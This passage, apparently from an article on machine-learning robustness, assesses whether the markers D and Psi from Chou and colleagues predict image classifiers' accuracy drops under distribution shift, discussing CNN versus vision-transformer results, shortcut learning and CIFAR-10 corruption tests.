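The markers gave a clear prediction for 14 of the networks in the published table and correctly identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. The markers were right much more often for convolutional networks (80 of 99 comparisons) than for vision transformers (12 of 27). The comparisons also aren't independent, because eight of the 14 networks are RegNets.

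Chou and colleagues interpret low values of $D$ and $\Psi$ as a sign that a network uses few features and uses them inefficiently, which they say is consistent with shortcut learning. This pattern is also consistent with other explanations. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning to represent the shape of a petal, so it may do badly on flowers even if it hasn't used any misleading cue.

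In their main tests, the researchers use new classes and train a new classifier for them, so these tests also measure something other than the accuracy drop discussed so far. When they kept the CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted the images with noise, pixelation or changes in brightness, the relationship with $D$ and $\Psi$ no longer held. ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one. The corruptions may have removed similar amounts of information for every network, so that those with higher ID accuracy stayed ahead. The networks may also have all relied on the same shortcut, which could explain any case of accuracy on the line.

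Better markers of this kind might still predict a network's general robustness, but they can't show what caused a particular drop, because they don't depend on the test images. For example, a bobcat classifier has the same $D$ and $\Psi$ whether the new camera points at an unfamiliar clearing or is out of focus.
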